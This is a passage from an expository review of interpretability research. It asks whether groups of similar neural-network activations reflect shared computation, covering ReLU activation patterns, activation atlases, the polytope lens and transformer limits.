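Before training, the last hidden layer's submasks showed no visible structure, so training must have produced the ten clusters. But the first hidden layer did show some structure before training. Random weights can preserve similarities between images, so a cluster could appear in an early layer even if the network had learned nothing.

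Srivastava and colleagues also tracked how the submasks changed during training. In the first few passes, a typical neuron changed state for up to 20% of the images from one pass to the next, but that share soon fell below 5%. They concluded that training first sorts the examples among subnetworks and then mostly adjusts the weights within each one.

### How activation atlases average neighbouring activations

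Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted to see what a layer represents over a whole dataset instead of for one image. They used InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and built each atlas in four steps:

1. Run one million training images through the network and record the activation profile at one random position in each.
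2. Project the million profiles onto two dimensions with UMAP, so that similar profiles mostly end up near each other.
3. Draw a grid over the result and average the profiles in each cell.
4. For each average, generate an image that produces similar activations in the network, and display it in the cell.

The grid cuts through the data at regular intervals whether or not it has gaps, so the cells are not clusters in the HDBSCAN sense. Averaging works well only when the profiles in a cell are alike. Averaging A (7, 7, 1, 1) and C (1, 1, 7, 7) from the toy layer gives (4, 4, 4, 4), which isn't the profile of any input, so the image for such a cell would show something the network never represented. UMAP reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Carter and colleagues also tried several clustering methods, including k-means and DBSCAN, but found the resulting images harder to interpret.

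In a middle layer, the atlas had regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text and people. Carter and colleagues labeled each cell using its attribution scores for the different classes. The water region supported "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore", and it didn't clearly separate lakes from oceans. A later layer was more specific. Sand and water were separate in the middle layer, and each supported "sandbar", but they appeared together in a cell of the later layer.

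Some regions seemed to have more than one use. One cell supported the classification "steam locomotive", but it also seemed to help the network identify scuba divers, apparently because an air tank is round, shiny and metallic. Another responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the network more likely to classify it as a great white shark. It did, although a large enough baseball changed the classification to "baseball".

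Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches changed the answer to the intended one in about two out of five images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared the patches with random noise, to check that a patch wasn't just hiding the original object. The experiment tested a prediction from the atlas, but it changed the input rather than the neurons. Because a baseball affects many neurons at once, the result doesn't show that the shared detector caused the change.

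The atlas is also limited because it depends on the UMAP settings and grid size, and because researchers can't line up the atlases of two layers or two networks. Three years later, Bäuerle and colleagues replaced the grid with clusters of whole images.

### Choosing the neurons that mark a concept

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, returned to on/off states, but looked for a small set of neurons that the members of a group share. They started from one target image and found its nearest neighbours by Hamming distance, which they called Configuration distance. For a photograph of a stage, the closest neighbours were other stages and a picture labelled "oboe". Euclidean distance gave worse neighbours, including a spider's web and a dishrag.

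Even the closest neighbour of the stage differed from it in the states of 2,741 neurons, so requiring the whole pattern to match would put most images in groups of their own. Chang and colleagues therefore keep only the neurons that best distinguish the neighbours from all other images. A neuron qualifies only if it has the same state in every neighbour. Its score is the difference between the share of neighbours in which it is on and the share of other images in which it is on. The example below uses made-up numbers for eight neighbours.

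| Neuron | On among the neighbours | On among other images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Q | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |
| R | 0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| S | 75% | 5% | excluded |

If the researcher wants two neurons, the method picks Q and R. It leaves out P because P is on in almost every image, so it barely distinguishes the neighbours from the rest. The group then consists of every image with Q on and R off, including images that were not among the original neighbours. As R shows, a neuron can help to mark a concept by being off. Using fewer neurons gives a broader group. Chang and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 neighbours and 9 to 15 neurons, and they call the resulting group a Relaxed Decision Region.

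One group contained pictures labelled "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker", all showing a person with something like a stick. Chang and colleagues also trained networks only to tell cats from dogs, then checked whether the groups separated breeds. In ResNet50, when they started from neighbours by on/off state, an average of 41% of the images in a group had the same breed as the target, over 50 targets. This fell to 31% with cosine neighbours and 25% with Euclidean ones. On/off states had a smaller advantage over cosine in VGG19 and none in MobileNetV2. Selecting neurons also helped, since the nearest neighbours by on/off state reached only 33% in ResNet50 without it.

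So the networks represented differences between breeds that weren't in their labels. It is unclear whether they learned these differences from the task, because animals of one breed share colours and shapes, and the comparison did not include raw pixels or an untrained network.

Chang and colleagues also used their method to explain mistakes. One network labelled a French bulldog as a Saluki, a long-legged hound, and the selected neurons responded to the legs. The researchers concluded that the long legs had caused the mistake. This is plausible, but they inferred it from where the neurons responded and did not report testing it by switching those neurons off.

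### From words to tokens in large language models

Language models contain far more profiles to cluster, because each token in each text has its own. Hierarchical clustering usually needs the distance between every pair of items. Elman's stream had about 377 million pairs, and he found it impractical to display as a tree. A million tokens would have about 500 billion pairs. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) write that hierarchical clustering gives coherent groups but only works on small datasets, while k-means needs little computation but may give less coherent groups. Their alternative learns a list of representative profiles and assigns each token to one of them, using close to the same amount of computation as k-means.

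*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) used k-means to group the token activations in each layer of models trained on program code. The researchers compared the groups with known syntactic categories, and annotators labelled 500 of the groups. As in Elman's work, each group contains tokens that the layer represents similarly.

### What a susceptibility cluster measures

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) clustered a different kind of measurement, which they call a susceptibility, in Pythia-14M, a small language model with 14 million parameters. A susceptibility measures how a part of the model would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data.

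To estimate it, they sample many slightly altered versions of the trained weights. For each version, they take a measurement of one attention head (a single unit of an attention layer) and calculate the model's loss on the chosen token, which is higher when the model gives that token a lower probability. The susceptibility of head C to token y in context x is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the measurement of the head, ℓ is the loss on y after x, and L is the average loss over all text. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose there are only three altered versions:

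| Version | φ | ℓ − L for token 1 | ℓ − L for token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For token 1, the loss falls as φ rises, so the covariance is −0.13 and the susceptibility is +0.13. For token 2, the loss rises with φ and the susceptibility is −0.13. Repeating this for every head gives each token in context a list of numbers, and the clustering compares these lists.

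A susceptibility therefore differs from an activation, which comes from one run of the model with fixed weights and depends only on the text so far. After "3 *", for example, the model has the same activations whether the next token is "4" or "t", but the two tokens have different susceptibilities. Two tokens can have similar activations and very different susceptibilities, or the reverse.

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 text collections, or 780,000 in total. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many internal links and few links to tokens outside the group, which gave 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and those used for italics fell into different clusters, as did the opening brackets in "f(x)" and "(a)". Other clusters contained different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should"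 and "would" after a subject.

A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their members. Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with the results of another method, sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation profile from a few "features". They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters, or 51%. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The researchers warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster.

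In larger Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters' members were still closer together than random sets of tokens. Clustering the larger models directly gave fewer groups, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, and that these models may respond to more patterns at once.

They conclude that the two uses of the opening bracket involve "different computational mechanisms", but the evidence supports a weaker claim. In their theory, each token's list of susceptibilities is a weighted sum, in which the weights depend only on the statistics of the text and the terms depend on the model. Two tokens can therefore end up close together because they follow their contexts for similar reasons in the text, provided that the model responds to those reasons. Their closeness shows that the heads respond similarly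 to an increase in either token. To show that the same heads produce both predictions, the researchers would have to ablate those heads and look at the output.

### Reasoning functions and the steering test

Some language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) call these "thinking models" and compare each with its base model, the version before it was trained to reason this way. They studied nine pairs, with thinking models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

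To find groups, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the token activations within each sentence of a thinking model's reasoning and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Sparse autoencoders often have many thousands of features, but the researchers allowed only 5 to 50 so that each feature would act as a broad category. For their final tests, they chose between 5 and 15. They then had another language model describe the function of sentences from each category. They were looking for steps such as checking a result, going back to try something else, or setting a subgoal.

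The categories were fairly stable. Venhoff and colleagues trained one of the autoencoders five times from different random starts, and on average 93% of the features in one run had a close match in another. For the same model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label written by a person. These checks make it less likely that the categories are accidents of training the autoencoder, but they don't show whether the categories affect the model's answers.

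In the steering test, the base model writes the solution while the thinking model runs alongside it. If both would choose the same next token, nothing changes. If they disagree, the autoencoder assigns the thinking model's current activations to a category, and the researchers add a vector for that category to the base model's activations. The base model then chooses the token. The researchers had trained one vector per category beforehand to make the base model more likely to produce the thinking model's tokens. They trained separate vectors because the autoencoder finds directions along which activations vary, and these may not be the ones that affect the output.

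They measured success by the share of the gap in accuracy that steering closed:

(steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

For example, one 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 95.5% with steering, and its thinking model scored 97.2%, so steering closed about 94% of the gap between the two models.

On average over three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It closed far less for models trained by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for these models. In their detailed results, the four purely distilled models average 8.5%, and the average reaches 11% only with a fifth model that had both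 kinds of training.

In tests on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, while choosing a category at random closed only 20% to 28%. The choice of category therefore explains much of the large effect, although a quarter to a third of the improvement remained without it. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model worse than it was without steering.

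Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps that its base model could already perform. Their results support the idea that adding a single vector can produce a kind of step in many different problems. But the thinking model determines throughout where to steer and which category to use. The test also changes activations in the base model, whereas the groups come from the thinking model, so it doesn't establish that all sentences in a category pass through the same components of the thinking model. The researchers accept that the poor results for distilled models could mean that distillation changed how the model reasons, or that their way of training the vectors didn't work well.

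### How training may produce groups within a class

Labels are an obvious reason for the ten digit clusters, but not for finer groups such as breeds within "dog" or tilts within the digit 1. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer studied how such finer groups might arise in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (2026). They made artificial inputs, each a list of 500 numbers containing one of 30 patterns plus random noise. They sorted the patterns into two classes and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons to predict the class. The labels did not distinguish between patterns in the same class.

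The network separated the patterns anyway. In the neurons with the most influence on the output, inputs with some patterns of a class produced increasingly large sums before the ReLU, while inputs with other patterns of that class produced smaller ones. Some neurons separated two patterns of the same class more strongly than patterns from different classes. Different neurons responded more strongly to different patterns, so together they could cover the whole class.

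Peiffer and colleagues attribute this to how ReLU affects training. The gradient for a neuron's weights is a sum over the training examples, and an example contributes nothing if the neuron is off for it. Suppose there are 100 examples each of patterns J and K, and a neuron's random starting weights switch it on for 70 of the J examples and 30 of the K examples. J then has more than twice as much influence as K on how the neuron's weights change.

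The two patterns separate because of difficult examples, whose noise makes them resemble the other class. As the network learns to classify the easy examples, the difficult ones account for more of the remaining error, and from about the sixth pass they dominated the changes to the weights. They tend to reduce the neuron's response to both patterns. J has enough active examples to offset this, but K does not. As the response to K falls, the neuron switches off for more of K's examples, which weakens K's influence further. Eventually the neuron is on mainly for J, and other neurons have to classify K.

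This happened only in the class whose examples benefited from a higher activation of the neuron. It did not happen when Peiffer and colleagues removed the ReLU, used a single hidden neuron, or reduced the noise. In those cases, the neurons separated only the two classes and accuracy was about 80%.

If the same process occurs in larger networks, it would explain why inputs of the same kind have similar submasks, since each neuron would be on for the kinds it favours and off for others. It would also explain why the groups can be finer than the labels. Because the random starting weights determine which patterns a neuron favours, two training runs could form the same groups with different neurons. But the direct evidence so far comes from a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data. Peiffer and colleagues point to similar effects in standard image networks, but leave testing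 their explanation in those networks to future work.

### Which claims about common processing the studies support

The studies differ in what they measured and in whether they intervened, so they support different claims.

| Study | Best-supported claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | Representational | Words with similar uses had similar profiles, although their input codes were unrelated |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Representational | Images with the same label had similar on/off states, but only after training in the last hidden layer |
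| Carter and colleagues | Representational, with a hint of a causal claim | Patches changed the network's answers as the atlas suggested, but the researchers changed inputs instead of neurons |
| Chang and colleagues | Representational | The selected neurons identified similar images, without a test of their effect on the output |
| Gordon and colleagues | Similar response to a change in the training data | This measures more than similar activations, but doesn't identify the components that produce a prediction |
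| Venhoff and colleagues | Representational for the groups, and a limited causal claim for the vectors | Adding a category's vector changed the base model's answers, but the groups came from the thinking model |
| Peiffer and colleagues | Representational | They explain how neurons come to respond alike to inputs of one kind |

None of these studies establishes the procedural claim that a network follows the same steps for every member of a group. *Cluster Paths* (2025) comes closer to stating it. The study clusters the activations in each layer and describes an input by the sequence of groups it passes through. Its hypothesis is that two inputs with the same sequence go through the same intermediate concepts. Agreement in every layer is better evidence than agreement in one, but each group still supports only a representational claim, and two inputs could move from one group to the next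 through different neurons.

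## When does the same pattern guarantee the same computation?

Nothing so far proves that the network did the same computation for every member of a group. For ReLU networks, there is a proof for one case, when two inputs switch on exactly the same neurons in every layer. The network then applies the same formula to both. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but real inputs rarely meet its condition, and it doesn't apply to modern language models.

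### The formula for one hidden layer

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of input numbers, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the hidden and output layers, and b₁ and b₂ hold their biases. W₁x + b₁ gives each hidden neuron's sum before the ReLU. D(x) is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entry for each hidden neuron is 1 if the neuron is on for x and 0 if it is off. Multiplying the sums by D(x) keeps those of the neurons that are on and sets the rest to 0, as the ReLU does.

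If two inputs have the same binary pattern, D is the same matrix for both, and the expression simplifies to

f(x) = Ax + c, where A = W₂DW₁ and c = W₂Db₁ + b₂

with the same A and c for both inputs. Mathematicians call such a function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, affine.

For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output y = 2h₁ − h₂. Each of its four activation patterns has its own formula for y.

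| Pattern (h₁, h₂) | Inputs with this pattern | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 |
| (1, 0) | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| (0, 1) | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | −x₁ − x₂ + 1 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |

The input (3, 1) gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, so y = 4 − 3 = 1. The input (3, 2) gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 4, so y = 2 − 4 = −2. Both inputs have the pattern (1, 1), and the formula x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 gives y for both. If a positive y means "cat" and a negative y means "dog", the network labels the first input a cat and the second a dog, although it applied the same formula to both. Their activation profiles, (2, 3) and (1, 4), have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so a researcher could not have detected the opposite labels from either measure of similarity.

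The same neurons are on for both inputs, but a neuron can affect the output more for one input than for the other. Setting h₁ to zero would lower y by 4 for (3, 1) and by only 2 for (3, 2). The guarantee gives some support to a causal claim, because the same neurons feed the output through the same weights, but it doesn't determine how much each neuron contributes.

A shared activation pattern supports the procedural claim more directly, at least at a very fine level of description. A ReLU works like an if-statement, and two inputs with the same pattern take the same branch at every neuron. But this can be true of inputs that have little else in common. A classifier with no hidden layers has no branches, so it applies the same formula to every photograph, even if it correctly distinguishes cats from dogs. It processes all photographs alike in this sense, but researchers hope to learn something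 else from a group of inputs that share a pattern.

### Several layers

With two hidden layers, the network computes

f(x) = W₃ D₂(x) (W₂ D₁(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

With D₁ and D₂ both fixed, the network is again an affine function, now with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) gives the expression for any number of layers. Each extra layer adds another matrix of zeros and ones, and the two inputs must agree on all of these matrices to guarantee the same computation.

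A matching pattern in a single layer does not guarantee the same computation. Suppose the example network passes y through one more ReLU neuron, z = max(0, y). The input (3, 1) then has the full pattern (1, 1, 1) and the formula z = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, which gives z = 1. The input (3, 2) has the full pattern (1, 1, 0) and the formula z = 0. A researcher who recorded only the first layer would see (1, 1) for both inputs and wrongly conclude that the network applied the same formula to them.

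Similarly, if two photographs produce the same pattern in the last hidden layer, the same formula is guaranteed from that layer's inputs to the network's output, but the network may have applied different formulas to them in earlier layers. Even if all the patterns in one of the last-layer clusters that Srivastava and colleagues found were identical, they would not guarantee the same computation through the whole network.

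All inputs with the same full pattern form an activation region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that these regions are convex, so a straight line between two inputs in a region never leaves it. If two photographs share a full pattern, for example, every blend of them does too. In the original two-neuron network, the point (3, 1.5) is halfway between (3, 1) and (3, 2). It has the same pattern as both and gives y = −0.5, halfway between their outputs of 1 and −2.

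A linear region, where one formula gives the output, can contain several activation regions. In the network with z, the inputs (3, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 0) have the patterns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), but the formula is z = 0 for all three. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes the general case, in which a whole layer is off, so the patterns in earlier layers don't affect the output. Researchers also disagree on the exact definition of a linear region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares several definitions, some of which require the region to be connected.

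A shared full pattern is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a shared formula. Different patterns rarely seem to give the same formula, since *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* also proves that most activation regions typically have different gradients, and so different formulas. Different formulas can still be nearly the same, so the next question is how much the formula changes when two patterns almost match.

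### How much can one neuron change the formula?

Suppose two patterns differ in one neuron of a single hidden layer. Switching that neuron on adds

(outgoing weights) × (incoming weights)

to A, and its outgoing weights times its bias to c. In the example, h₁ has incoming weights (1, −1) and an outgoing weight of 2. Going from the pattern (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes the weights on x₁ and x₂ from (−1, −1) to (1, −3), a difference of 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2). In a deeper network, the layers before and after the neuron can magnify or shrink this change.

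The Hamming distance between the two patterns is 1 whatever the weights are. If the outgoing weight of h₁ were 200, the same flip would change the weights in the formula by (200, −200). If it were 0.002, the flip would barely change them. A small Hamming distance therefore puts no upper limit on the change in the formula, and a large one doesn't guarantee a large change.

Two inputs that lie very close together on either side of a border between regions get similar outputs, even though the network may respond quite differently to further changes in each. A neuron's sum is zero at the point where it switches on, so the formulas on the two sides give the same output at the border. Elsewhere, the formulas differ by the outgoing weight times the neuron's sum, which grows with distance from the border.

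### Real inputs rarely share a full pattern

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how often inputs share a full pattern in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If n inputs fall into m activation regions, their redundancy ratio is

(n − m) / n

The ratio is 0 if every input has its own pattern and close to 1 if thousands of inputs fall into a few regions. The five inputs A to E from the toy layer have three patterns, so their ratio is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. He and colleagues also describe the ratio as the proportion of examples that share a pattern with others, but that proportion is 4/5 = 0.8 for these inputs, not 0.4.

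The ratio was almost zero in nearly every network they trained. Nearly every training image had its own pattern, so the guarantee applied to almost no pairs of images.

How often images share a pattern depends partly on how many patterns are possible. Three neurons have only 2³ = 8 possible patterns for MNIST's 60,000 training images, while 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵. When He and colleagues increased the width of a network with one hidden layer, its redundancy ratio fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. An untrained network also had a ratio of almost 0 on MNIST, so unique patterns don't show that a network has learned anything.

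For random inputs, the ratio in trained networks was above 0.8. He et al. propose that training shrinks the regions around real data and leaves distant regions mostly unchanged. Their measurements of region size fit this explanation, but the random inputs came from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, while an MNIST image typically has a length of about 9 as a vector. The random inputs were therefore much closer together than the digits were, and that alone could make them share patterns.

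The patterns were nearly all different, but images of the same digit had similar patterns. He et al. ran k-means on the patterns with k = 10, gave each cluster the digit label that fitted it best, and counted the correctly labelled images. They also classified images by the labels of their nearest neighbours.

| Network trained on MNIST | Nearest neighbours | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
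| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

DenseNet-28's patterns contained the information needed to identify the digits, because nearest-neighbour classification worked almost as well as in the other networks. But the k-means clusters didn't match the digits. For example, if three clusters each mixed two digits and three other digits were each split between two clusters, the accuracy would be about 70%. So a poor clustering result doesn't show that a network treats the members of a class differently.

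The images in each of these clusters have similar patterns, which is evidence that the networks represent them similarly. The guarantee doesn't apply to them because it requires identical patterns. The networks in the table also use max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring activations. The position of the largest activation depends on the image, so two images with identical ReLU patterns are guaranteed to share a formula only if those positions also match.

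He and colleagues found shared patterns more often when they looked at single layers. In networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, nearly every image had its own pattern in the first layer, but those patterns identified the class poorly. In later layers, more images shared each pattern, and the patterns identified the class better. Exact matches are therefore most likely in the late layers, where they cover the smallest part of the computation.

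Craighero and colleagues used this layered structure to group MNIST images. Their algorithm first groups images that have the same pattern in the last hidden layer. If the network predicts different labels for images in a group, the algorithm divides the group by the patterns in the layer before, and so on back towards the input. It stops dividing a group once all its images have the same predicted label.

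They tested three networks, each with five hidden layers.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Accuracy | Mean group size |
|---|---|---|
| 32, 32, 32, 32, 32 | 98.3% | about 4 |
| 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 95.8% | about 3 |
| 32, 16, 12, 10, 8 | 97.2% | about 5 |

Most groups were small, but some had up to 2,000 images. Most misclassified digits were alone in their groups, while correctly classified ones tended to be in larger groups. Small groups also contained more images that the network classified correctly at some point in training but later got wrong. Craighero and colleagues suggest that the network is more confident about images in large groups.

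The groups can be large even though the redundancy ratios are near zero, because members of a group need not share a full pattern. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs are in the same group because they have the same last-layer pattern and predicted label, although their first-layer patterns differ. The use of predicted labels may also help explain why misclassified inputs end up alone in their groups. A digit that is hard for the network to classify probably shares a pattern with digits that get other labels, so the algorithm keeps dividing its group. Group sizes therefore partly measure how consistent the network's predictions are.

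The regions also depend on how a network is trained. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) found that different optimization techniques produced completely different linear regions at similar accuracy. Two images that share a region in one network may therefore fall in different regions of another network with similar accuracy.

### The polytope lens

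If almost no two inputs share a full pattern, a useful theory has to cover patterns that are similar but not identical. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a theory. Activation regions are polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. Black and colleagues wanted a unit of description that would handle the effects of ReLUs better than single neurons or directions (weighted combinations of neurons). Single neurons can also have several unrelated meanings.

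Black and colleagues record a binary pattern over a run of layers and call it a spline code. Two polytopes that share a border have codes that differ in one neuron, so the rest of the path through the network is the same. They infer that polytopes with similar codes apply similar formulas on average, as long as no neurons have unusually large weights. On this view, the basic unit of meaning is a group of neighbouring polytopes rather than a single one.

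The condition about weights is necessary, as the example with an outgoing weight of 200 shows. It is also unclear how different two patterns can be and still count as "neighbouring". The stage photograph that Chang and colleagues studied differed from even its nearest neighbour in thousands of neurons. Thousands of small changes to a formula could largely cancel out or add up to a very different formula.

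Black and colleagues tested three predictions in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small. Their results are more informative about where the borders lie than about the formulas on either side.

**Groups of nearby polytopes should have a single meaning.** The researchers used HDBSCAN to cluster activation profiles from both models. Most clusters had a single theme, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA letters in GPT2-small. Clustering GPT2-small's spline codes also grouped similar content, such as decimal points in numbers or phrases about spans of time. This suggests that similar codes often go with similar content, but the researchers judged the themes by looking at examples. They also found directions that seemed to keep one meaning across many polytopes, so some meanings may not need the polytope description.

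Borders between activation patterns should be denser between classes than within them. Researchers tested this by dividing the Hamming distance between two codes by the Euclidean distance between the activations, to allow for the greater distance between images of different classes. In the trained InceptionV1, codes for images of the same class differed less per unit of distance than codes for images of different classes. The gap was small but statistically very clear, and it widened in later layers. It was absent in an untrained network, so training seems to have caused it.

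Scaling activations up or down should change the predicted class where borders are dense, but this prediction only partly held. When Black and colleagues multiplied an image's activations in one layer by ever smaller numbers, they found a dense band of borders about halfway to zero. But when they scaled the activations up, the predicted class often changed in places with few borders. They suggest that large activations can move a long way even if the formula barely changes.

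None of these experiments directly tested whether similar codes go with similar formulas. Black and colleagues mention a way to test this by subtracting one code's matrix A from the other's and taking the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example network, going from (1, 1) to (0, 1) gives √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, while going from (1, 1) to (1, 0) gives √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. Both flip a single neuron, but the first changes the formula twice as much. In a ReLU network, the rows of A are the gradients of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so a researcher can compute A for any two images without listing the regions between them.

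In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing the assumption. They took training images, shifted each by up to a few pixels in different directions, and followed straight lines from one shifted copy to the next. Along each path, they counted the linear regions and measured how far the network's output strayed from a straight line between the endpoints. If every border between regions changed the formula by a similar amount, the output should have strayed further on paths with more regions.

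The two measurements were nearly unrelated. Their rank correlations in two convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that the paths had the same order on both measures. In another test, Gamba and colleagues trained increasingly wide versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after making 20% of the labels wrong. The number of regions kept rising with width. The output's deviation from a straight line rose until the network was just large enough to fit every training label, then fell, as did the error on new images.

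This result supports the polytope lens's idea that neighbouring regions can have very similar formulas, especially in large networks. But it also suggests that the number of borders between two inputs, a measure much like Hamming distance, is a poor guide to how differently the network processes them. Black and colleagues say they are not sure whether the benefits of the polytope lens justify its complexity.

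### Why the guarantee fails for transformers

The guarantee depends on a network having only a finite number of formulas, one for each pattern. But modern transformers have components whose multipliers vary smoothly with the input. A simple check is to double the input, which should double the output if the formula is fixed, linear and has no constant.

| Component and made-up input | Output | Output after doubling the input |
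|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron with sum 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SiLU neuron with sum 1 | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| Attention over two tokens | 7.3 | 19.6 |
| Normalization of the list (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

SiLU multiplies a neuron's sum by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the sum, from 0.73 for a sum of 1 to 0.88 for a sum of 2. A binary pattern would record the neuron as on in both cases, without the difference in the multiplier. GELU behaves similarly. Many recent models use SwiGLU, which multiplies a SiLU output by another number that depends on the input.

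Attention is a bigger problem because an attention head computes its weights from the input. It compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to, uses the results to give each token a weight, and adds up the tokens' values in proportion to those weights. In the table, the query is 1, the keys are 1 and 0, and the values are 10 and 0. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 × 10 = 7.3. Doubling the input doubles the queries, keys and values, which raises the first token's weight to 0.98 and the output to 0.98 × 20 = 19.6. The formula for the output has therefore changed even though every ReLU neuron is in the same state as before.

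Normalization layers rescale the activations according to their overall size, so doubling the input doesn't change their output. As with attention, recording which neurons are on gives no information about the multiplier these layers apply.

In transformers that use ReLU in their feedforward blocks, the guarantee holds only within each block, because attention and normalization come before and after it. If two tokens have the same pattern in one block, that block applies the same affine formula to both. GPT2-small uses GELU, so even this guarantee doesn't apply to the clusters that Black and colleagues found in it. They mention an extension of the theory that replaces each 0 or 1 with a probability and blends the formulas accordingly, but they leave the problem of attention open.

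Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that for a single input, adding up the effects of one matrix per token still reproduces a language model's output vector almost exactly. He ran a sequence through the model, froze the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for that sequence, and computed the matrices that were left. The relative error was around one in a million at standard 32-bit precision, in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

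Golden says that language models are not piecewise linear, although the title could suggest that they have linear regions like those of ReLU networks. His matrices are accurate only for the sequence that produced them. A matrix that reproduces one output is also weak evidence by itself, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output. The ReLU guarantee is useful because the same matrix works for two different inputs.

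Golden also took the matrices from a middle layer for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", multiplied them by the input vectors for the tokens of another phrase, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's activations at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge, which it had not mentioned before. So the frozen matrices contain a good deal of information about the phrase that produced them, and they can differ considerably between sequences.

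*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) finds that the number of linear regions a transformer can attain grows exponentially with depth. This result concerns the functions transformers could represent with suitable weights, and does not imply that a trained language model applies one formula to all inputs that activate the same neurons.

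## Do the groups match differences in processing that are known in advance?

The guarantee for ReLU networks covers almost no pairs of real inputs, so researchers need another way to check whether groups of similar activation profiles reflect differences in processing. One option is to test the groups against a known difference. Suppose a network gives a set of inputs the same label, some because of one feature and the rest because of another. A researcher who knows which feature led to each label can cluster the inputs by activation profile alone, then check whether the clusters match the two features.

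The inputs need to share a label because a late layer separates inputs with different labels anyway, as the ten digit clusters showed. The researcher also needs to know what the network relies on. The photographs of people holding fish could not serve as a test, for example, because nobody had established whether the network used the fish or the person. The researcher can either train a suitable difference in processing into the network or first discover one by another method.

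### Clustering activations to find planted examples

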